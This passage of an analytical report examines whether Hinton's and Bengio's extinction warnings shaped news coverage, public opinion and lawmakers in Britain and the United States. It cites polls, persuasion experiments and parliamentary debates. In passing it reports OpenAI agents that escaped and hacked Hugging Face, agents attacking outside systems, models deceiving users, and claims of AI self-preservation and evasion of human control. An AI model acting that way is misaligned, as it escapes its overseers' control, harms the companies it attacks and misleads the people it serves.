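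If the number of extinction stories jumped sharply on 1 May, and most of them quoted Hinton first, that would be strong evidence that he changed the coverage. If the number had been rising steadily since the pause letter, he would look more like a prominent new voice in coverage that was already growing. The counts from June 2023 onwards would show how long any jump lasted and whether reporters still quoted the two men when neither had done anything new.

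Even this test would measure only how Hinton's announcement affected a press that was already curious about AI because of ChatGPT. It also wouldn't show whether editors responded to his fame, his resignation or his change of mind. Coders could record which of the three each article mentions first, but an editor's reasons for running a story don't always appear in it.

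## Whether the warnings persuaded the public or crowded out other harms

Americans are much more likely to think of AI as a possible cause of human extinction than they were in 2022. But the increase was slowest in the year Hinton left Google and the extinction statement appeared. Persuasion experiments also give little reason to think that a famous scientist's name makes the warning more convincing.

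### How many people think of AI unprompted

The longest series of results comes from the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of existential risks, asks Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Answers such as "robots" or "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not.

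| Period | Share naming AI | Rise in points | Standard error | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | 7% to 12% | 5 | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | 12% to 15% | 3 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 15% to 24% | 9 | 3.2 | 0.45 |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | 24% to 34% | 10 | 3.7 | 1.25 |

The standard error shows how much the rise would typically vary by chance if the Observatory repeated both surveys with new people. For two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *n* people in each survey, it is:

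√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

Hinton's departure and the extinction statement both came between April 2023 and April 2024. With 300 people in each survey, the rise from 12% to 15% has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. If opinion had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

The warnings may still have had an effect, because the results fit anything from a fall of about 2.5 points to a rise of about 8.5, which would have been large. The other three rises are all at least twice their standard errors, so chance is a less likely explanation for them.

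The first rise came before Hinton left Google. It could partly reflect the pause letter, which Bengio signed, and Hinton's "not inconceivable" remark, since both date from March 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* suggests that news coverage of ChatGPT caused the rise, and at least 80 per cent of each group surveyed that April had heard of the chatbot. The Observatory links the latest rise to faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer" of 2026.

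The Observatory admits that its method is rough and that some participants do not take the questions seriously. It recruits participants through Prolific, an online survey platform whose American users are unusually liberal and educated, and does not adjust the results to match the population.

Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked 1,452 British adults almost the same question in the summer of 2024 and did adjust the results. It estimated that 9 per cent of the population would name AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear and similar weapons. The survey came more than a year after the two scientists' warnings and nine months after the Bletchley summit. The polling company YouGov gave Britons a list of threats in 2023, and 17 per cent chose AI or robots. Some people may find the danger plausible only once someone suggests it, or may feel silly raising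 it themselves.

### Agreement without much worry

A larger poll gives a better test of the immediate effect. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, surveyed 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June, just after the statement came out, and compared the results with a similar survey from mid-April. They estimated that 68 per cent of adults worried "only a little bit" or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life, down from 71 per cent in April. An adult picked at random in June had a 52 per cent chance of being more worried than one picked at random in April, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Worry had changed very little, if at all, despite the alarming headlines between the two surveys.

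Yet 59 per cent agreed with the extinction statement and 26 per cent disagreed. In a YouGov poll of American voters the following month, 70 per cent agreed. The statement was new, so there is no earlier figure to show whether its signatories changed anyone's mind. People can also agree that something should be a global priority without worrying about it or supporting a particular law.

Elsey and Moss also asked respondents to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15 per cent and the mean was 26, but the most common answer was only about 1 per cent. In the previous survey, which offered words instead of numbers, about two thirds had called extinction "not at all likely". Many people evidently do not use percentages as forecasters do. Hinton's later estimate of 10 to 20 per cent would not have been new to the typical respondent, because it includes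 the public's median answer.

Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the statement appeared, not at the start of the month, when Hinton left Google. Even that peak was low. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025 and found far more interest in "AI suicide" after news reports about people who killed themselves following conversations with chatbots. The Bletchley summit had little effect on searches for extinction. Search data can show curiosity, but not whether people believed what they read.

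### Experiments on messages and speakers

Only one of these experiments is known to have used a news item about Hinton or Bengio. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed each of seven groups of 50 Americans one item and asked the same questions before and after. The Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* lists the items, which included a Fox News article about Hinton's "not inconceivable" remark and a CNN video of Stuart Russell. The table compares four items that featured named experts, one of them Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI would kill everyone.

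| Item | People more aware of AI as an extinction risk | Rise in average estimate of extinction | Rise in likelihood of voting on a pause, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, article in Time | 48% | 11 points | 1.5 |
| Russell, CNN video | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| Gary Marcus, CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.2 |
| Hinton, Fox News article | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.1 |

The article about Hinton did worst on every measure, while the one about Russell, who had not changed his mind, did well. But with 50 people in each group, the 18-point gap in awareness has a standard error of about 10, so it could be due to chance. The outlet may also explain the gap, since about 55 per cent of the people who read the Fox article expressed some trust in Fox, compared with more than 80 per cent for each of the other three outlets. The participants answered before Hinton left Google, so the experiment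 can't show whether his resignation made him more persuasive.

No group saw an unrelated item, either. People who have just read about AI and extinction will naturally mention AI when asked again what could cause extinction.

An earlier test by the Existential Risk Observatory, on 500 Americans and Dutch people in December 2022, also gives little support to the idea that famous people are more persuasive. An article mostly about Stephen Hawking had an unremarkable effect. A CNN video that included Hawking had a much larger effect, but most of it was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary film-maker.

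AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* is the most direct test of an appeal to experts. It gave each participant one of eleven texts. Ten argued that AI is dangerous, and the eleventh, a control, argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants estimated the chance of extinction or severe loss of human power before and after reading. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising these estimates, behind even the text about music.

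One explanation is that the argument gave 5 per cent as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. The participants' average estimate was already 24 per cent, so the figure may have reassured some of them. The survey had only about 45 people for each text, and its organisers called it "scrappy". The argument also cited experts in general, so the survey does not show how people would respond to Hinton's or Bengio's name.

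Warnings about extinction also seem to be a poor way to get people to act. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages, 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall. This method ranks messages against each other, so warnings about existential risk could still persuade some people. The researchers also wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, which is different from what makes them believe a claim.

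A longer argument can change minds, at least in a willing audience. At a Harvard book event in March 2026, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gave a short talk and answered objections and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares surveys that 89 people completed before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies went largely unchecked, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them.

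That audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the speaker helped write the study, and there was no comparison group. The result is better evidence that explaining the danger at length persuades people than that a famous messenger does, because Soares is much less famous than Hinton.

The research firm Engagious came closest to comparing how well warnings from authority figures and actual events persuade people. In July 2026 it played liberal and conservative focus groups a message that cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the warnings were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August the firm replaced the three names with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped and hacked Hugging Face, and the new message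 was much more persuasive. All three men run AI companies, so warnings from scientists might have been more persuasive than theirs. Most participants had not heard of the incident, so it is less likely to explain much of that summer's rise in awareness.

None of these experiments varied the speaker while keeping the message the same. Another experiment, on AI's effect on the environment, compared a scientist with a journalist and found that the messenger made very little difference. But its messages did not concern extinction, and its result is weak evidence about the influence of a Nobel laureate. To test the two pioneers' authority, researchers would need to give people an identical warning and randomly attribute it to Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman or nobody. They would also need to tell some participants that Hinton or Bengio had changed his mind, to separate the effect of that change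 from the effect of fame.

To win support for regulation, a persuasive speaker may also need to offer a remedy. For *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, an Oxford master's student tested several emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message raised people's sense of risk the most, but showing that regulation could work seemed to matter even more for winning support for it. Hinton had not offered a remedy in his first interviews.

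### Trust in AI scientists

An appeal to authority works only if people respect the authority. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that a representative sample of Americans rated AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists and scientists in general on credibility, prudence, bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. Prudence was the main problem, because people thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. The ratings did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025.

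People who already think AI scientists are careless may readily believe Hinton and Bengio when they say the field has created a danger, but they have less reason to trust the two scientists' judgement about how large the danger is or what to do about it. An argument that lists eminent AI researchers therefore starts at a disadvantage compared with a similar argument about climate change. However, attitudes to AI science are less divided by party than attitudes to climate science, so neither side is as likely to reject the speaker automatically.

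AI researchers fare better when compared with other sources of advice on AI. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, university researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, so Bengio's university post probably helps him with the public. International bodies and researchers at non-profits also ranked highly. However, one in five people trusted nobody, rising to 30 per cent of those most concerned about AI's long-term effects.

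### The charge of distraction

Critics of the warnings worried that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing. In June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging app, called the warnings a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problems regulation needed to solve. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, feared the warnings would divert money and legislators' time.

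Some people in the industry agreed. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that speculation about the future should not crowd out nearer challenges.

The argument that extinction warnings crowd out other harms depends on attention being limited. People take cues from one another about what matters, so a dramatic danger can draw attention away from a duller one. But talk of extinction might instead displace subjects unrelated to AI, or make people more curious about all of AI's harms.

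Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some people saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they saw, participants worried more about problems such as bias and job losses than about catastrophe. "The public discourse shouldn't be 'either-or'," Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

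The experiments are good evidence against the claim that a warning about extinction automatically makes people care less about other harms. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage, which a few headlines in a survey cannot reproduce. They also measured public concern, while Buolamwini worried about money and legislation.

Google searches provide a rough check over a longer period. An AI governance analyst, who is closer to the extinction camp than to its critics, compared search interest in existential risk with interest in 14 related topics, campaigners and organisations from January 2022, adjusting for general interest in AI. For ten of the 14, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. More interest in existential risk went with slightly fewer searches for copyright and AI ethics, but more for the Algorithmic Justice League and Emily Bender, a linguist who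 criticises claims about AI's abilities. The method assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely because a single news story could easily affect both.

Foundations also kept funding work on AI's present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's group $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to the institute that Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. These grants show that funding did not collapse immediately, but foundations plan months ahead, and nobody knows what they would have given without the warnings.

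The charge that warnings of extinction crowded out other harms is more plausible for official meetings, where time is fixed. Three of the four discussions of risk at the Bletchley summit covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had said that existing international and national bodies were better placed to deal with present harms, but this division of labour is reasonable only if those bodies deal with them.

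Some people who fear extinction now recommend talking about present harms first. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public pressure over jobs and children could lead to safety testing and outside audits, which would later help prevent catastrophes. They admit this pressure might instead produce only parental controls for chatbots.

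## Whether legislators and officials changed how they treat extinction risk

Legislators have talked much more about AI since ChatGPT's release, and a few now talk about extinction. British politicians who raise the subject often cite Hinton or Bengio, but ministers have not changed policy in response. In the United States, the fastest reaction came in September 2026, after warnings from one researcher who had just left Anthropic and another who still worked there.

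### What legislators talk about

In *When Politicians Talk AI* (2025), Suter, Ma and colleagues at the University of St Gallen compared debates about AI from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore's Parliament and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Using language-processing software and their own reading of the transcripts, they found that debate about AI rose steeply in all four legislatures after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation.

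Suter and colleagues did not find extinction among the main concerns in any of the four legislatures. American legislators talked about defence, Singaporeans about the economy and workers' skills, and members of the European Parliament about ethical governance. Swiss legislators said less about AI and focused mostly on regulation. Discussion of AI rose after ChatGPT's release, but the warnings of May 2023 came in the same period, so the timing does not rule out that they contributed.

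Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the stories that members of the European Parliament told about AI in the parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024. These stories hardly changed, even after ChatGPT, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, a German research centre unrelated to the Center for AI Safety. This is compatible with the previous finding, since members can talk about AI more often and still tell the same story. The story was that governments can control AI if they coordinate their rules, which is close to the opposite of what Hinton and Bengio feared. Ursula von der Leyen read the extinction statement aloud to the parliament in September 2023, but this evidently did not change the story.

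Nobody seems to have published a count of "extinction" or "superintelligence" in the Congressional Record or in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. For Congress, the closest substitute is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blog post from January 2026. Its author used one AI model to search for every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. The search found no substantial quotation from 151 members. About 20 members, or roughly 4 per cent of Congress, seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously.

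The post lists 21 such members with a remark or other evidence for each, and seven of them cared mainly about losing a race to China. Only Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, names a converted pioneer in the quoted remarks. He said that while thoughtful people "like Dr. Hinton" worried about the end of humanity, Congress should not ignore it, even at odds of one in a thousand. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, made the same argument without naming anyone, saying that people who had helped create the technology called it an existential threat. The author admits that the scores are noisy, and the list includes only some of what members have said.

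Some members of Congress had also heard the warning from other people. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that a witness named Beall described superintelligence as one of the largest existential threats at a House hearing on China, and that Representative Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. In April 2026, another group of House members met for an informal discussion that "took a turn toward the existential", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Min's office, but members also raised sexual deepfakes and federal workers who might be giving sensitive data to chatbots.

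### What local officials believed

The best survey of American officials covers local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of elected officials from counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents. The survey had 524 respondents in May and June 2022 and 504 a year later. The second wave began around the time Hinton left Google and continued after the extinction statement appeared.

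| Officials' answers | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| AI's effect on the US up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's effect on the US up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Hatz and colleagues asked about topics including surveillance, jobs, democracy, mental health and the risk of war between great powers, but none of the listed items was about extinction. The closest question was about effects up to 2100. An official who feared human extinction would presumably have answered "very negative", but so would one who expected mass unemployment. The researchers asked people to explain that answer in their own words, and it would be useful to count how many explanations mention human survival.

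ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure and Altman's testimony all came between the two survey waves or during the second. Hatz and colleagues write that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the wider surge in regulation, but that they cannot rule out other influences. If the polling organisation kept the date of each response, researchers could at least compare answers from before and after the extinction statement.

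The main analysis found a significant change between the two years in officials' general support for regulation, but not in their views on particular effects or policies. An alternative analysis, which treated "I don't know" as missing data instead of a neutral answer, found that officials had become more pessimistic about the economy, democracy and misinformation. They may therefore have become more worried about familiar problems, but the survey cannot show whether they became more worried about extinction. More than half also said they did not know enough to make decisions about AI.

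The Long-Term Future Fund, which finances work on existential risk, paid for the survey. The lack of a direct question about extinction is therefore surprising, but it hardly suggests bias towards the subject.

### Who cites the scientists in Westminster

British debates show more clearly how politicians use the two scientists' names. On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where MPs debate without a binding vote. Of the 16 MPs who made speeches, only he and Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru named Hinton or Bengio, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025). On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence, and four of the ten peers who spoke before the minister named one of the two (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

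| Speaker | Scientist named | What the speaker used the name for |
|---|---|---|
| Iqbal Mohamed, Commons | Both, with Russell | To show that loss of control is a serious concern and that Britain needs an AI bill |
| Ben Lake, Commons | Both | To support a global ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe |
| Lord Strasburger, Lords | Hinton | To support a moratorium |
| Baroness Foster, Lords | Hinton | To support a treaty like those on chemical weapons |
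| Lord Clement-Jones, Lords | Bengio | To argue that AI systems already show signs of self-preservation |
| Lord Tarassenko, Lords | Hinton | To show that experts disagree about how close superintelligence is |

Mohamed quoted only the higher of Hinton's two estimates, "more than 50%". He had thanked two people from PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful systems, for helping him prepare. He was the only speaker to use the word "extinction". Most of the others talked about scams, deepfakes, copyright, bias and chatbots that give dangerous advice.

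Tarassenko's speech shows that a politician can cite a famous scientist without endorsing the scientist's remedy. He contrasted Hinton, who thinks superintelligence is close, with LeCun, who thinks it is far off, and said a moratorium would be unenforceable. He instead wanted an expert commission and a consultation on the pros and cons of legally requiring companies to open their models to safety testing. A few days later, on the day Bengio's second full report came out, he cited Bengio as its chair and again asked ministers to set up a group of experts, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

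Other peers accepted the danger and still opposed the moratorium. Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, agreed that serious people put the risk at "10% or so", but he feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would carry on while Britain stopped. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Both objections concern enforcement and diplomacy, on which Hinton has no special authority, so another warning from him would probably not have persuaded either of them.

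Peers cited company leaders at least as often as scientists, and five of the ten cited Amodei or Hassabis. Lord Hunt, the Labour peer who had secured the debate, relied on both executives and did not name Hinton or Bengio. Three weeks earlier, Lord Fairfax had opened another Lords debate with a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about AI systems that might evade human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Fairfax asked ministers to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction" (Westminster Brief).

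### What ministers replied

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered the December debate by saying that regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it, and that the government did "not speculate on legislation". He praised the AI Security Institute for testing more than 30 models. He named neither scientist and did not mention extinction. In response to Lake's call for a global ban, he said that Britain was working with its allies on standards.

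On 26 January, the government told the Lords that experts still disagreed about what superintelligence means and whether anyone can achieve it, according to Westminster Brief. Three days later, Baroness Lloyd, replying to the moratorium debate, said that one of the Institute's priorities was tracking abilities that might help AI evade human control. She also mentioned £15 million for research on keeping AI in line with human values. But she promised neither a moratorium nor a bill, and she ended by talking about investment, data centres and Britain's ambition to lead in AI. The peers' speeches so impressed lovkush that he predicted, in *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, that people who dismiss these dangers would soon be on the fringe. But Lloyd's reply suggests that a government can take the danger seriously and still leave its policy unchanged.

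The clearest case of a minister using Bengio's authority came a year earlier, at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited the International AI Safety Report "led by Yoshua Bengio" for the possibility of risks from AI models themselves. He said losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic and that countries must avoid it "at all costs". The speech reaches the second of the four levels because Kyle both mentioned Bengio and used the report's argument. That same month, however, the government removed the word "safety" from its institute's name.

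### ControlAI's campaign

Campaigning by ControlAI, an organisation that wants to prohibit superintelligence, could explain the British debates better than the scientists' fame does. Since late 2024 it has briefed members of the British and devolved parliaments one at a time and asked them to sign a statement. Hunt and Foster both thanked ControlAI for its support, and its staff watched the December debate from the public gallery.

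ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatures by 5 May 2026, 93 of them from Westminster, according to an assessment that lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum. About three staff did the work, starting with no contacts in Parliament. The assessment compares this with Zero Hour, a climate campaign that gained the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years. That is about 45 a year, compared with 70 a year for ControlAI at Westminster. The writers belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and they disclose the conflict of interest. Getting 93 signatures from Westminster is impressive for such an unfamiliar subject, but it is fewer than one in ten members of the two houses.

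The statement is also more cautious than some descriptions of it. Its first sentence reports that "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies" have called extinction risk a global priority. The signatories themselves then say that superintelligence would compromise security and that Britain should introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems. A politician can therefore sign without personally estimating the chance of extinction. Hinton and Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement before they won their Nobels, so the prizes made the campaign's opening line stronger than it could have been a year earlier.

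In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez explains how she cited Hinton and Bengio in her briefings. As a policy adviser at ControlAI, she briefed more than 70 politicians between late 2024 and May 2025, about a third of whom signed. She expected them to ask how if she simply said that AI posed an extinction risk, and she thought she lacked the authority to convince them alone. So she quoted the extinction statement, gave them the list of signatories and explained who Hinton and Bengio were. When some politicians answered that chief executives were just promoting their products, she pointed out that the two scientists had given the same warning and that Hinton had left Google to speak about it.

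The most direct evidence that the scientists' authority affected legislators is this account from a campaigner who watched them read the list. But it is her own account, and she also showed them press articles and experiments in which models deceived their users, and told them about a poll in which 87 per cent of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She recalls that one common reaction to the list was "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." ControlAI could test how much the two names matter by leaving them off the list in a random half of its briefings.

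The scientists and the campaigners therefore did different jobs. Hinton and Bengio had been famous for years before any member of the Lords asked for a moratorium, and the requests came after campaigners had visited members and given them a specific proposal. In Kingdon's terms, ControlAI was the persistent advocate. It could have shown politicians Altman's and Amodei's signatures without the scientists', but it would have had a weaker answer to the suspicion that the warnings were hype.

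Ministers were much harder for the campaign to reach. The assessment counts 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The technology department held nearly nine meetings with industry for every one with anyone else. This gap in access helps explain why backbenchers changed their language and the government did not, though it does not show that lobbying decided policy, since ministers have good reasons to meet companies.

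On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors tabled the campaign's most concrete proposal, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by early May. In July the Labour peer Luciana Berger, who led the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that she wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as a national and global security threat (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). She pointed to the OpenAI agent that had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. But her first complaint was that Britain depended on American and Chinese models.

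ControlAI also works in Canada, where one staff member met about 100 legislators in nine months. The assessment credits these meetings with several hearings on superintelligence. Hinton appeared before a Canadian Senate committee on 26 February 2026, and the chair introduced him as a Nobel laureate and the "Godfather of AI" (Senate of Canada, 2026). The committee had begun studying AI's effects on the country before he testified.

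### Donors and staff in Washington

Donor money, rather than the pioneers' warnings, may explain any change in how Washington treated extinction risk. In October 2023 POLITICO reported that Open Philanthropy, which had also funded the Center for AI Safety, was financing fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies through a program run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics saw the program as a way for donors who feared extinction to influence legislation from inside government. Horizon describes itself as non-partisan and says it does not direct the fellows' work.

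Thorstad estimates that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk. Sums like this can pay for staff, research and lobbying for many years after a scientist testifies, so donors plausibly helped keep Congress's attention on the subject. But a fellow's salary is evidence only that donors had access to Congress, not that they wrote legislation. To credit them with a particular clause, a historian would need drafts or emails that show who proposed it, and the same evidence is missing for Hinton and Bengio.

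### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic and still worked there, replied that Coxon was correct and put the risk at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger also said that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

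Politicians from both parties responded within days to warnings from Anthropic researchers. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington needed "to wake up". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate commerce committee, pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of the House. President Trump said he had no such concerns. A Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg (*More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, 2026) and Geo News (*US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, 2026) linked the alarm to AI agents that had hacked outside systems. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency".

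Hinton briefed senators on 16 September at Bernie Sanders's invitation. The calls for new rules had begun about a week earlier, so his briefing cannot have started them. Congress had not responded comparably to his own similar estimates.

One possible explanation is that legislators trust insiders more than eminent scientists. Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger spoke against his employer's commercial interest while still working there, which Hinton had said he could not do at Google. In Calvert's model, Hubinger's warning should therefore carry particular weight. Both men also knew the newest systems, whereas Hinton had left the industry in 2023.

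But earlier insiders did not get the same response from Congress. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) lists Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever among those who had raised the alarm before Coxon. When Leike and Sutskever, two senior researchers, left OpenAI in May 2024, Congress responded with far less urgency. The main difference in 2026 was that AI agents had escaped and attacked other companies. Members of both parties had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, soon after OpenAI disclosed what its agent had done and more than a month before Coxon resigned. So the incident may have been enough to produce a bill, and the insiders then made the danger urgent for many more politicians.

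Four resignations and one hacking incident are too few to separate these causes, especially since AI became much more capable between 2024 and 2026. The scientists may also have helped by making the idea familiar beforehand. Beyer and Wasserman Schultz had accepted the argument from expert warnings months earlier. Sanders chose Hinton rather than Coxon to explain the danger to colleagues, which suggests that a famous scientist is still useful for confirming someone else's warning.

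The News International reported that Coxon's letter had brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together behind one bill, which it said years of hearings had failed to do. This slightly overstates the letter's effect, since Blumenthal and Hawley had already agreed on a joint framework in 2023. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence that September. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these measures by early December, and each would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.
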